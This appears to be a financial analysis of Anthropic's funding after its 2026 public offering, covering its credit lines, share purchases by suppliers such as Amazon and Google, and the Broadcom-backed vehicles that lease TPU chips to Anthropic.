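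Anthropic may not be able to raise such sums again if its growth stalls. In May, investors valued the company at $965 billion, about 20 times its annualized revenue, which had just passed $47 billion. At the offering, its valuation was about 22 times annualized third-quarter revenue. If investors keep paying a similar multiple, a fall in revenue will lower the share price just as Anthropic needs more outside money.

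The amount Anthropic raises by selling a given stake depends heavily on the share price. It sold about 7% of itself for $65 billion in May and about 8% for $117.6 billion in November. At half the November price, the same number of new shares would have raised $58.8 billion, less than the first year's commitments.

### A credit line from the banks

Rijo lists a credit agreement among the contracts that Anthropic filed with its prospectus. In May 2025, Anthropic arranged a five-year revolving credit facility of $2.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic raises $2.5B in debt to finance growth investments* (2025). With a revolving facility, the borrower can borrow up to the limit, repay and borrow again, with no fixed repayment schedule. It owes only fees until it draws on the facility.

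Anthropic's credit line grew as its public offering approached. In August 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic’s pre-IPO credit facility set to exceed $10 billion, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) reported that the facility was on course to exceed its target of roughly $10 billion. Bloomberg later reported that Anthropic was about to finalize an expansion to $15 billion, led by Morgan Stanley, according to AInauten's *Anthropic Finalizing $15 Billion Pre-IPO Credit Facility*. The $15 billion figure comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter.

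Press coverage of the credit line has focused on its size rather than its interest rate, its covenants, or how much Anthropic has drawn. Covenants are conditions a borrower must meet, such as holding a minimum amount of cash. Breaking one can let the lenders refuse further loans or demand early repayment. Covenants could matter a great deal in a downturn, because a company is most likely to break one when it most needs the money.

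Even if Anthropic can draw the full $15 billion credit line, it would cover only about two and a half months of the commitments due in the first year and add less than 7% to the $230 billion of cash. AInauten suggests that the line lets Anthropic sign compute contracts without waiting for the proceeds of the offering. That would have been useful in September and October, but it matters much less now that the offering has closed.

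The size of the credit line is also weak evidence of how much banks would lend Anthropic based on its creditworthiness alone. Banks often lend to a company before it lists in the hope of earning fees from the share sale, and may accept a lower return on the loan as a result. The seven lenders behind the 2025 facility were Morgan Stanley, Barclays, Citibank, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Royal Bank of Canada and Mitsubishi UFJ, and all seven banking groups later helped to manage Anthropic's public offering.

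### Customers can leave sooner than Anthropic can

Businesses that pay by usage supplied about $13.1 billion, or 80%, of Anthropic's first-half revenue, according to Kahn. Many of them can leave at short notice, while Anthropic is committed to Google until July 2033.

At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of "remaining performance obligations", or revenue under contract that it had not yet recorded. According to EconoTimes, the measure consists of deferred revenue, which customers have generally already paid for services Anthropic still has to provide, and revenue Anthropic has yet to record under contracts that customers cannot cancel.

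The $10.8 billion of contracted revenue is less than Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter. On the same date, its purchase commitments and future leases came to $587 billion, so it had less than two cents of contracted revenue for every dollar it had promised to pay. The cash still to come from those contracts is smaller by any amount customers had already paid in advance.

So far, Anthropic's customers have been spending much more. Rijo reports that its net revenue retention was about 900% in September, meaning that customers who were already buying a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and about 250 of them more than $10 million. With so many customers, Anthropic doesn't depend on any single one renewing a contract.

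Spending under pay-by-use contracts rose ninefold in a year, but it can also fall quickly. PitchBook said that models less than six months old produced 80% of third-quarter revenue. This suggests that customers readily switch to better models, including, potentially, a competitor's. A lender would have to assume that Anthropic will keep releasing models its customers prefer throughout a five-year chip lease.

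Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it must expand its revenue rapidly to generate the cash for its commitments. Williams estimates that its annual revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic also warned about its revenue that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all", but companies put warnings like this in almost every prospectus.

Kahn reports that Anthropic has been trying to narrow the gap by moving business customers to multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel. These customers promise to spend a minimum amount in return for a lower price per token, the unit of text by which Anthropic charges. Anthropic makes the same kind of deal as a customer of Google and Amazon. The contracts make Anthropic's revenue more certain but reduce what it earns from a given amount of compute. Anthropic would also need far more of them, because even double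 the June figure, $21.6 billion, would cover less than a third of the commitments due in the first year.

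## Suppliers that buy Anthropic's shares

Several of the companies that Anthropic pays for compute also own part of Anthropic. By late November 2026, suppliers had paid roughly $64 billion for its shares and for notes that convert into shares, and had promised up to $27.5 billion more if certain conditions are met. Most of this is equity rather than credit, but some of Amazon's money is in interest-free loans.

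The totals and the table leave out Google's investments before 2026, as well as anything Microsoft, Nvidia and Micron put into earlier funding rounds.

| Supplier | Paid | Still conditional | What releases the rest | Anthropic's commitment to the supplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $18 billion | Up to $15 billion | New compute capacity | At least $110.0 billion |
| Google | About $30 billion | Up to $10 billion | Revenue targets, and conditions in other compute contracts | At least $121.3 billion |
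| Microsoft | $1 billion | Unclear | — | At least $47.2 billion |
| Nvidia | $10 billion | Probably nothing | — | Indirect, through companies that rent out its GPUs |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | Up to $2.5 billion | Delivery and deployment of chips | Over $20 billion |
| Broadcom | $1 billion | Nothing | — | $125.2 billion of chip rent |
| Micron and TSMC | $1.5 billion | Nothing | — | Indirect, through chip makers |

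### Amazon

Amazon bought $8 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. In April 2026, when the companies agreed on their ten-year cloud contract, Amazon promised to invest another $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later, according to InterCapital. In May, Amazon put $5 billion into Anthropic's Series H round. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) adds up the amounts in Amazon's accounts to $18 billion and reports that the Series H purchase left $15 billion of the $20 billion available. Forlini reported this $15 billion in October as "potential financing" from Amazon.

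The remaining money comes in installments of $5 billion. Zinner writes that an installment becomes available when Anthropic meets capacity milestones in its contracts with Amazon, whereas capefearadvisors, drawing on Amazon's quarterly report, writes that Amazon must meet milestones for delivering compute. Either way, Anthropic gets the cash as it takes on more of Amazon's capacity, and if Amazon builds late, both the compute and the cash may arrive late. The offer expires thirty months after Anthropic's listing, in May 2029.

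The contract also limits Amazon to 12% of Anthropic, and Amazon has chosen not to waive the limit. Amazon's older notes had $6.2 billion of principal outstanding before the public offering, which converts into about 1.84 billion shares at roughly $3.37 each. According to capefearadvisors, only 293 million of those shares fitted under the cap when Anthropic listed. The remaining notes, with about $5.2 billion of principal, are still debt. Amazon can convert more of them at the end of each quarter if the cap allows. At maturity, Anthropic has to repay whatever is left in cash, or Amazon can deduct it from money it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements.

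Amazon held 14.6% of the outstanding shares after the offering. The contract presumably measures the cap against a larger total that includes shares Anthropic has not yet issued.

Because of the cap, the next $15 billion could also become a loan. Amazon gets shares for new money only up to the cap, and Anthropic owes the rest on interest-free notes. Amazon already has more than 1.5 billion shares waiting for room under the cap, so most of any new money would probably start out as debt. Amazon would normally prefer the shares to repayment as long as they were worth more than the principal.

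### Google

Fortune (2026) reported that Google committed up to $40 billion in April, with $10 billion paid immediately and $30 billion dependent on milestones. The prospectus describes a March agreement in which Google bought about $10 billion of preferred shares and offered up to $20 billion more. The maximum further investment in the prospectus is therefore $10 billion lower than the one Fortune reported.

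Google probably put $10 billion of its conditional $30 billion into Series H. Anthropic said the round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already committed, $5 billion of it from Amazon. If Google supplied the other $10 billion, $20 billion of its conditional offer would remain, just as Amazon's purchase in the same round reduced its offer from $20 billion to $15 billion. That $20 billion would match both Forlini's figure for Google and the $20.0 billion commitment to an unnamed private company listed by Google's parent, Alphabet.

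Forlini's figure went out of date a few weeks later. Google had an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the offering price, and any purchase reduced what Anthropic could request afterward. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google used the whole option on 20 November, which left $10 billion for Anthropic to request. Google now owns 13.4% of the company and its stake is capped at 14.99%, so it should have room to take shares for the remaining $10 billion too.

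Anthropic can request that money until December 2030 if it meets conditions linked to compute contracts with third parties and reaches targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months. Google can defer the part linked to revenue. Anthropic says it has exceeded the targets in the past, but the money is least certain to arrive after a year of disappointing sales, when Anthropic would need it most.

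### Microsoft and Nvidia

Microsoft and Nvidia announced their investments together on 18 November 2025. Microsoft promised up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, "a portion" of the two companies' investment was part of the Series G round in February 2026.

In November 2026 Nvidia bought another $10.0 billion of shares and Microsoft another $1.0 billion. Nvidia's accounts for the quarter to October 2025 listed an agreement to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and capefearadvisors infers that the November purchase fulfilled it, which is plausible because the amounts match. But if Nvidia had already paid something in February, at least some of the November money must have gone beyond that agreement. The February portion may have come entirely from Microsoft.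 It is also unclear whether Microsoft's $1.0 billion is part of its original $5 billion.

Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft grew from $44.9 billion at the start of November to $47.2 billion in the final prospectus. Nvidia's interest is less direct, because it sells GPUs to companies that rent them to Anthropic, including SpaceX. Nvidia may have been paid for many of those GPUs before Anthropic pays its rent, but its shares in Anthropic give it a reason to care whether Anthropic keeps paying.

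### AMD and the smaller buyers

AMD agreed in July 2026 to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as it delivers chips and Anthropic puts them to use. The supply agreement covers up to two gigawatts of capacity, and AMD expects deployment of the first gigawatt to start in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists About $2.5 Billion AMD Stock Purchase* (2026). AMD paid $2.5 billion early, at the public offering, so the first milestones, which would have released that money, will bring Anthropic no extra cash.

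An investment that grows with chip deliveries resembles a rebate. If Anthropic buys $20 billion of AMD's chips and AMD buys $5 billion of Anthropic's shares, Anthropic's net outlay is $15 billion. Unlike a 25% discount, however, this arrangement reduces the other shareholders' stake in the company, because AMD receives shares for its $5 billion.

Broadcom and the memory maker Micron each bought $1.0 billion of shares in November, and an arm of TSMC, which manufactures chips for other companies, bought $0.5 billion. Micron had already invested in Series H, alongside its competitors Samsung and SK hynix.

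Suppliers paid $26.0 billion in the November placement, but Google and AMD had already promised $12.5 billion of it. If Nvidia's purchase also fulfilled an earlier promise, only $3.5 billion was new. Adding the $26.0 billion to the amounts these companies had announced earlier would therefore count the promised money twice. Anthropic still benefited from receiving the promised money early, because it no longer has to meet the conditions attached to it.

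### Terms missing from the published contracts

Anthropic filed the financing contracts among exhibits 4.1 to 4.7 of its prospectus. According to Rijo, the seven exhibits are a specimen share certificate, an investors' rights agreement, and five financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom. One of the Broadcom agreements covers the loans for chip rent.

Anthropic redacted the revenue targets on which Google's investment depends, the units of capacity on which Amazon's depends, and several prices at which notes convert into shares. American securities rules allow a company to withhold terms that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors.

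Outsiders therefore know the size of each promise but can't estimate when Anthropic will collect it. Amazon's next $5 billion could arrive in a few months or in more than two years. Google's targets are especially hard to judge now that Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed. The third quarter's 47% growth may be far above the targets, or the targets may rise steeply each year.

### One dollar from Amazon and back

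Suppose Amazon pays $1 for new Anthropic shares, and Anthropic spends that dollar on computing from Amazon. Amazon has its dollar back, records $1 of revenue and still owns the shares. If providing the computing costs Amazon 65 cents in electricity, hardware and staff (an invented figure), Amazon also records 35 cents of operating profit.

Buying the shares did not count as an expense, because Amazon exchanged cash for another asset. But Amazon has 65 cents less cash than when it started. In effect, it has supplied computing that cost it 65 cents and received shares priced at $1.

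Amazon's first-year revenue looks healthy whether Anthropic's valuation later rises or the company fails. If the valuation rises by half, Amazon's shares are worth $1.50 and it records a gain of 50 cents, separately from its cloud revenue. If Anthropic fails, Amazon writes off the original dollar. After the 35 cents of profit, its total loss is 65 cents, the same as the cash it spent.

Gains on the shares have so far been much larger than the revenue from Anthropic. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion on 30 September, more than thirteen times the $18 billion it had paid. The paper gain of about $221 billion is twice the minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon over ten years. At the offering price of $83, the shares and unconverted notes together would be worth about $289 billion.

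Amazon reports this gain in more than one place. It revalues the convertible notes every quarter and records the change in other comprehensive income, which bypasses net profit. At the end of September it valued its preferred shares at the last price it could observe, the Series H price. An increase in that value normally counts towards net profit. Amazon's net profit could therefore show only part of the gain.

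The same notes are a debt for Anthropic, so it took a charge of $94.3 billion as they rose in value in the first nine months of 2026. Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion on 30 September, $15.7 billion more than Anthropic's figure of $130.5 billion. Some difference is normal, because the borrower's creditworthiness affects how it values its own debt, but neither company has explained why this one is so large.

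Google's gain is harder to find because Alphabet has reported that its investment gains come "largely from a private company" without naming the company. Anthropic isn't required to list Google or Amazon among its principal shareholders, because that list covers only voting shares and both companies hold non-voting stock. Cape Fear Advisors compared eighteen relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, and found that the companies on both sides had named each other in only four.

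### How much of each bill the money could cover

The next table shows each supplier's investment as a fraction of what Anthropic has committed to pay that supplier. The maximum assumes that Anthropic receives all of the conditional money and that Microsoft invests its original $5 billion in full, plus the $1 billion from November.

| Supplier | Already paid, as a share of the commitment | Maximum share |
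| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 16% | 30% |
| Google | 25% | 33% |
| Microsoft | At least 2% | 13% |
| AMD | At most 12.5% | At most 25% |
| Broadcom | 0.8% | 0.8% |

If Anthropic buys the extra TPU capacity it expects from 2028, which could cost $125–150 billion, Google's maximum could fall to about 15%. Google is only one of the providers of that capacity, so the actual figure would be between 15% and 33%.

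Share purchases by all suppliers, including Nvidia, Micron and TSMC, total at most about $96.5 billion, or 11% of the $900.9 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend. Anthropic has already received most of this money, which forms part of its cash. The $27.5 billion still to come would cover less than five months of the $70.7 billion due in the first year.

The percentages also change over time. When Microsoft and Nvidia announced their deal in 2025, they promised to invest up to $15 billion, half of the $30 billion Anthropic had committed to spend. A year later, the figure is 34%, even with Microsoft's extra $1 billion, because Anthropic's commitment to Microsoft has grown faster.

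Supplier money covers a larger share of the early payments. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum payments average $11.0 billion a year to Amazon and $16.5 billion to Google. The $25 billion that Amazon has paid or offered since April 2026 would cover about 2.3 years of its minimum, and Google's $40 billion would cover about 2.4 years. If Anthropic spent only the minimum, spread evenly, neither company would collect more from these contracts than it had invested until about autumn 2028.

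### Whether the suppliers are creating their own demand

Critics of such deals worry that a supplier can make demand for its product look stronger than it is. For example, a cloud company invests in an AI lab, the lab signs a large contract with it, and the cloud company reports the contract in its backlog of sales agreed but not yet delivered. Other investors see the backlog and pay for more data centers. If the lab could afford the contract only because of the cloud company's investment, those investors have mistaken the supplier's own spending for a customer's.

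Some features of these deals support the worry. Amazon and AMD release more of their investment as Anthropic receives more of their hardware. Anthropic's $110.0 billion makes up about 19% of the $578 billion backlog that Amazon's cloud business reported at the end of September. Before the prospectus became public, PitchBook (2026) wrote that Anthropic had deployed $126.8 billion of capital without generating any cumulative free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and buying equipment. If so, Anthropic would seem to be paying its suppliers with investors' money.

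But Anthropic had not spent most of that capital. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised about $141 billion and still held $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. If nearly all of the suppliers' money was still unspent, little of it could have returned to them as payments for computing.

Customers have recently paid most of Anthropic's compute bill. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, about 58% of its revenue. The worry about suppliers buying Anthropic's shares was much better founded in the first half of 2025, when compute and infrastructure cost about twice Anthropic's revenue, so investors had to provide at least half of the money.

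However, the customers aren't completely separate from the suppliers. Sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). Most of the businesses that buy there are presumably independent, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which invest in Anthropic, also buy Claude for their own use or products. If these three bought, say, a tenth of what Anthropic sold in the third quarter, the other customers would still have brought in $15.3 billion, well above the compute bill.

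The ratios limit how much supplier money could inflate the backlog. Even if Amazon pays everything it has offered, its $33 billion is only 6% of its cloud backlog, and the other $77 billion of Anthropic's minimum has to come from elsewhere. Anthropic's payments are also small relative to the suppliers' current sales. Cape Fear Advisors puts the average annual commitment at 1.5% of Amazon's revenue, 2.1% of Microsoft's and 4.1% of Alphabet's. Inflated demand is therefore a concern mainly for the backlog and for smaller suppliers such as Nscale, whose contract with Anthropic is worth about 23 times its revenue each year.

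Defenders of the deals are right that the suppliers' investments are small compared with everything Anthropic has promised to pay. Their argument is weaker for individual suppliers, since Google's investment could cover up to a third of the minimum Anthropic has promised to pay Google. That is too much to ignore, especially if the money arrives in the first few years.

Customers' current spending can't pay the rest either. Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year, roughly three times its third-quarter rate, to pay the average of $117 billion a year that falls due from late 2027 while keeping compute at 58% of revenue. It has grown faster than that before. Its suppliers' remaining $27.5 billion would cover only about 7% of the $380.9 billion due between October 2027 and the end of 2030.

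Supplier purchases could also inflate Anthropic's valuation, which would make it easier to raise money from others. Large cloud companies supplied 23% of Series H, and suppliers provided 22% of what Anthropic raised in November. Each supplier in November had agreed to spend a fixed dollar amount at whatever price the public offering reached, so they did not set the price. They may still have supported it, because without them Anthropic would have had to sell about 28% more stock to the public to raise the same sum, probably at a lower price.

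Even so, Anthropic could have gone ahead with the public offering without the suppliers, since it did not depend on the placement. Public investors, who had no compute to sell, bought $91.6 billion of new shares from Anthropic at the same $83 each. The suppliers' money was therefore mostly replaceable in November 2026. In a weaker market, Anthropic might struggle to replace it. A supplier deciding whether to invest more would then face falling orders from Anthropic and a fall in the value of the shares it already owned.

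## Vehicles that borrow to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic

Two special-purpose vehicles (SPVs) borrow money, buy AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Together they have lined up about $98 billion, compared with the $117.6 billion that Anthropic raised from shareholders in November. If Anthropic stops paying for the chips it leases, Broadcom could owe up to $29 billion under one deal and about $43.5 billion under the other, far more than the $1.0 billion it spent on Anthropic's shares.

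### The $35 billion deal

The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged the first deal in the spring of 2026. It pays for more than a gigawatt of TPU racks, which Anthropic agreed to lease for five years. The racks cost about $35 billion, roughly four times Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2025.

The vehicle raises the money by selling notes, a form of debt, to banks, insurers and other investors. It also sells a small amount of equity to an arm of Apollo. It spends the money on racks, which go into data centers that the cloud company Fluidstack rents. Anthropic pays rent on the racks for five years. The vehicle uses the rent to pay interest and repay the notes, and its owner keeps anything left over. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

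Lenders provide the money as the racks arrive, so the debt stays roughly in line with the value of the equipment they could seize. Epoch AI expects them to have lent about $24 billion by summer 2027, with roughly $10.5 billion still to come.

The deal closed on 8 June 2026, when, according to Broadcom's quarterly report, an "investor partner" took over the agreements to buy the racks and lease them to "a customer". Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, identified the partner as Apollo and the customer as Anthropic by comparing several companies' filings and announcements. The joint press release that Broadcom (2026) issued the next day names Anthropic. At closing, the lenders committed to provide the money but did not hand it over. Apollo (2026) describes the $35 billion as committed capital with a "multi-year draw schedule".

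### Who lent the money, and at what rate

The vehicle divided its debt into three tranches, or layers, each with its own interest rate and place in the order of repayment. The A1 and A2 notes are senior, so their holders are repaid before holders of the B notes. Most of the terms below come from people who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易* summarizes Bloomberg's report in Chinese.

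| Layer | Amount | Return | Buyers | Broadcom's support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 notes | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Banks | Yes |
| A2 notes | $24 billion | 5.75% | Institutions, including Apollo's insurer Athene | Yes |
| B notes | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | — | No |
| Equity | $0.8 billion | Whatever is left | Atlas SP, an arm of Apollo | No |

The A2 tranche was originally slightly larger. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, put it at $25 billion in early June, when Apollo and Blackstone were still looking for buyers. Earlier reports therefore describe a deal of about $36 billion.

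Reports also differ on the price of the B notes. Bloomberg's sources said the vehicle sold them at face value. According to 李's *博通联手阿波罗、黑石打造350亿美元AI融资平台，Anthropic成首个大客户*, the Financial Times reported a price of 98 to 99 cents on the dollar. A buyer who paid that price would earn roughly 9% a year instead of 8.5%.

The senior notes have private credit ratings in the middle of the investment-grade range, which covers borrowers that rating agencies consider fairly safe. Anthropic could hardly have earned such a rating with its own short record. The reported terms don't include maturity dates. If the last racks arrive in the second half of 2027, Anthropic will pay rent until the second half of 2032, and the lenders presumably expect to be repaid by about then.

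Apollo and Blackstone sold roughly half of the debt to other investors, according to Communications Today. Athene, which is part of Apollo, bought notes from a vehicle that another part of Apollo owns, so the sales to outside banks and institutions are better evidence than Athene's purchase that 5.75% was a market price.

### What Broadcom has promised

Cape Fear Advisors describes Broadcom's promise as a guarantee of the debt, while other accounts describe it as a residual-value guarantee, which covers a fall in the equipment's price. InforCapital reports that if Anthropic misses its rent for a specified period, the vehicle sells the chips, and Broadcom pays the A1 and A2 holders whatever the sale does not cover.

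Broadcom reports a backstop for "the customer's lease obligations over 5-year terms". Its exposure rises as the racks go into service and falls as Anthropic pays rent. So the backstop is formally a guarantee of the rent, but after a default it protects the senior lenders much as a debt guarantee would. The resale price of the racks affects only how much Broadcom has to pay on top of the sale proceeds.

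Under an ordinary residual-value guarantee, the guarantor has to pay if the equipment has lost too much value by the end of the lease, even if the tenant never missed a payment. Under the terms Broadcom reports, its exposure should fall to zero once Anthropic has paid all its rent, even if the old racks are worthless. But Broadcom has only summarized the contract, so it may also have made a separate promise about the racks' value at the end of the lease.

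The maximum exposure of $29 billion is slightly less than the $30 billion of senior notes. The staged deliveries may explain the difference, because rent on the first racks will have repaid some debt by the time the lenders pay for the last ones. The $29 billion is also a gross figure, because accounting rules require a guarantor to report the most it could have to pay without subtracting what it could recover by selling the collateral.

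Broadcom can afford the maximum of $29 billion. Its business brought in $10.5 billion of cash in the quarter that ended on 3 May, and at that rate would bring in $29 billion in less than nine months. S&P Global Ratings still judged the deal negative for Broadcom's credit, according to *Understanding Broadcom's $35 Billion AI Financing and Its Implications for Investors* (Miller, 2026). In The Information, Campbell and Pau call the backstop a risky way to boost demand for Broadcom's chips, and a bigger gamble than similar deals by Nvidia, which has more money.

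The backstop made the debt cheaper. The A2 notes pay 2.75 percentage points less than the B notes, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI points out that this gap is an upper limit on what the backstop is worth to lenders, because A2 holders also get repaid first. But the comparison doesn't account for the possibility that the vehicle could not have raised $34.5 billion at any reasonable rate without Broadcom.

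Meta gave lenders a similar guarantee for Hyperion, a Louisiana data center built for its own use, and the bonds traded much like Meta's own debt. In the Anthropic deal, the tenant and the guarantor are different companies, so lenders lose money on the senior notes only if Anthropic stops paying, the racks sell for too little to cover the debt, and Broadcom also fails to pay.

### A default on $100 of chips

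Suppose a vehicle buys $100 of chips, funded in roughly the same proportions as the real deal. Senior lenders supply $85 at 5.75%, junior lenders supply $13 at 8.5%, and the owner puts in $2. An AI lab leases the chips for five years and pays $24 at the end of each year. This rent is invented, and is just high enough to repay all the lenders in equal yearly installments. The senior lenders receive $20.04 of each payment, the junior lenders $3.30 and the owner $0.66.

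The lab pays for two years and collapses at the start of the third. The vehicle still owes $53.8 to the senior lenders and $8.4 to the junior lenders. It sells the chips, and a guarantor has promised to cover any shortfall on the senior debt.

| Party | Put in | Rent collected in two years | If the chips sell for $60 | If the chips sell for $25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senior lenders | $85.0 | $40.1 | Get $53.8 | Get $53.8: $25.0 from the sale and $28.8 from the guarantor |
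| Junior lenders | $13.0 | $6.6 | Get $6.2 | Get nothing |
| Owner | $2.0 | $1.3 | Gets nothing | Gets nothing |
| Guarantor | — | — | Pays nothing | Pays $28.8 |

The guarantor has to pay if the two-year-old chips sell for less than $53.8, a little over half of their original price. The senior lenders therefore recover the same amount at either price. Without the guarantor, they would lose more than half of the $53.8 they are owed if the chips sold for $25. The junior lenders lose $2.2 at the higher price and the full $8.4 at the lower one.

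Broadcom can also take over the lease as an alternative to a sale. In the example, the guarantor would pay $72 of rent over the remaining three years and could use the chips. All the lenders would be repaid, including the junior lenders it never promised to protect. If the chips would sell for only $25, taking over the lease makes sense only if the guarantor can earn at least $43 by renting them to someone else. Junior lenders could therefore recover everything or nothing, depending on which option the guarantor chooses.

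The example also assumes that the lab has no money left. If it had some, the vehicle or the guarantor would try to collect the rest of the rent. Anthropic has warned that certain defaults could make a large part of its lease obligations due immediately, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. In the example, the lab would then owe all $72 at once.

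Nobody knows whether $60 or $25 is the better estimate for TPUs. Cape Fear Advisors found that none of the companies' filings gives a resale value. TPUs may be harder to resell than Nvidia's GPUs, which many more companies already use. A sale would probably come at a bad time too, since Anthropic is most likely to default during a slump in demand for AI, when other labs would also have spare chips. Broadcom's chip sales would be falling when lenders asked it to pay.

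### Whose balance sheet shows the debt

Smalera reported before the closing that the parties intended the lease to be "off-balance-sheet". That is true of the notes, because the vehicle borrowed the $34.5 billion, not Anthropic. Noteholders must seek repayment from the vehicle first.

But Anthropic records the rent it owes on its own balance sheet when each lease begins. In the $100 example, the lab would record a lease liability of about $93 at an interest rate of 9%, close to the $98 that the vehicle borrowed.

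Anthropic would have to show the vehicle's debt in its accounts if accounting rules required it to consolidate the vehicle, or treat it as part of Anthropic. Share ownership alone doesn't decide this. According to Cape Fear Advisors, a company consolidates such a vehicle if it directs the activities that matter most to the vehicle's results and also stands to bear its losses or receive its benefits. Apollo's arm owns the equity, but Broadcom could lose far more, and Anthropic uses the chips. Anthropic's draft prospectus listed the Broadcom arrangements as leases, which suggests that it does not consolidate the vehicle, because rent paid to a consolidated vehicle would drop out of its accounts.

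Broadcom discloses the maximum it could owe under its guarantee, $29 billion, in a note to its accounts. It doesn't record the full amount as debt, because it expects to pay only if Anthropic defaults. A guarantor normally records a liability for the estimated value of the guarantee, which is usually much smaller than the maximum. Adding together the vehicle's $34.5 billion of notes, Anthropic's rent and Broadcom's guarantee would count the cost of the same racks three times.

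### The $63 billion deal

On 20 August, Bloomberg reported that Broadcom was in talks to raise over $60 billion more, and perhaps as much as $100 billion, to finance chips for Anthropic and other companies. Dina (2026), in *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips*, relays the proposed terms and reports that Apollo and Blackstone might take part.

The deal the lenders announced on 26 October was at the lower end of that range. It is for Anthropic alone, and Apollo is not among the lead lenders. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* attributes the figure for its senior debt to two people who spoke to Reuters.

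| | June deal | August talks | October deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total | $35.3 billion | Over $60 billion, possibly $100 billion | $63 billion |
| Senior debt | $30 billion | $60–70 billion | About $43.5 billion |
| Junior debt and any equity | $5.3 billion | About $30 billion | About $19.5 billion |
| Share with Broadcom's support | 85% | Part of the senior debt | 69% |
| Main lenders | Apollo, Blackstone and banks | Apollo and Blackstone, in talks | Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone |

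Funding without Broadcom's support has nearly quadrupled, from $5.3 billion to about $19.5 billion. Investors who provide it depend on Anthropic's rent and the resale value of the chips. Epoch AI argued in August that the unsupported B notes showed investors were willing to take direct exposure to Anthropic. The October deal is stronger evidence of this, but if Blackstone is charging well over 8.5% on the unsupported debt, the larger amount may reflect a better return rather than greater confidence in Anthropic.

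Broadcom describes its part in the October deal as "residual value support" equal to the senior debt. The press used the same phrase for the June deal, in which Broadcom was actually guaranteeing the rent, so the new promise may work similarly. On 27 October, Broadcom filed a notice with the American securities regulator under the heading for new financial obligations and off-balance-sheet arrangements, according to AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026). The filing suggests the promise is already binding.

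The financing is committed, but if the lenders again pay in stages, the vehicle will have drawn little of the $63 billion before deliveries start in 2027.

Together, the two deals could cost Broadcom up to $72.5 billion, or about seven times the operating cash it generated in the quarter that ended in May. Broadcom's exposures to the two deals will probably peak at different times, because Anthropic will be paying down the first while the second is still growing. The credit-rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but, according to KSL, has warned that risk would rise if Broadcom did several such deals in a short period. Broadcom's guarantee is worth less to each group of lenders as Broadcom extends it to more of them.

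Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone intend to make more of these deals. They want their joint financing program, the AI XPV Platform, to support over 20 gigawatts of chips for Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs through 2028. At the first deal's price of about $35 billion a gigawatt, that would cost around $700 billion. They have not committed to this target, and Broadcom could not support 85% of that sum with cash flow near its current level.

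### The $125.2 billion lease and the totals in the press

The October deal pays for chips covered by an April 2026 agreement. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* reports that this capacity will start arriving in 2027, in addition to the gigawatt due in 2026.

Anthropic has committed to lease TPUs for five years at $125.2 billion, excluding interest, probably for these 3.5 gigawatts. At about $35 billion a gigawatt, the racks would cost roughly $123 billion, which is close to that total. The rent averages $25 billion a year, more than 60% of what Anthropic was spending on all its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic money that could cover about a third of the rent.

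If the match is right, the $63 billion vehicle can buy only about half of the racks. The rest would still need roughly $60 billion, from another vehicle or a supplier's own cash. This would explain why Broadcom was discussing as much as $100 billion in August. The estimate is rough because newer TPUs may cost more or less per gigawatt than the first batch.

The $161.2 billion of Broadcom-related leases in Anthropic's draft prospectus is probably the sum of this $125.2 billion lease and the one from the deal that Apollo and Blackstone arranged in June, with interest left out of both. Subtracting $125.2 billion leaves $36.0 billion, about the size of the June deal. With interest, rent on the first batch would be about $42 billion on the terms of the $100 example, and the total would exceed $161.2 billion.

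The $161.2 billion could also be the rent on the larger lease alone, including interest. But Anthropic would then have left the June deal out of its Broadcom total, even though that deal was already signed and had Broadcom's backstop. Adding the two leases is the simpler explanation, but it remains an inference without an itemized total from Anthropic.

A third figure, $71 billion, is much harder to support. Park claims in *Anthropic SPVs Stack $71 Billion in Chip-Lease Debt in 60 Days* that Anthropic built up that much debt through vehicles that keep the hardware entirely off its balance sheet. In August, Park (2026) repeated the figure in *Anthropic’s $965B IPO Path Runs Through Seven Compute Corridors Across Three Continents* and mentioned a further $36 billion deal in preparation.

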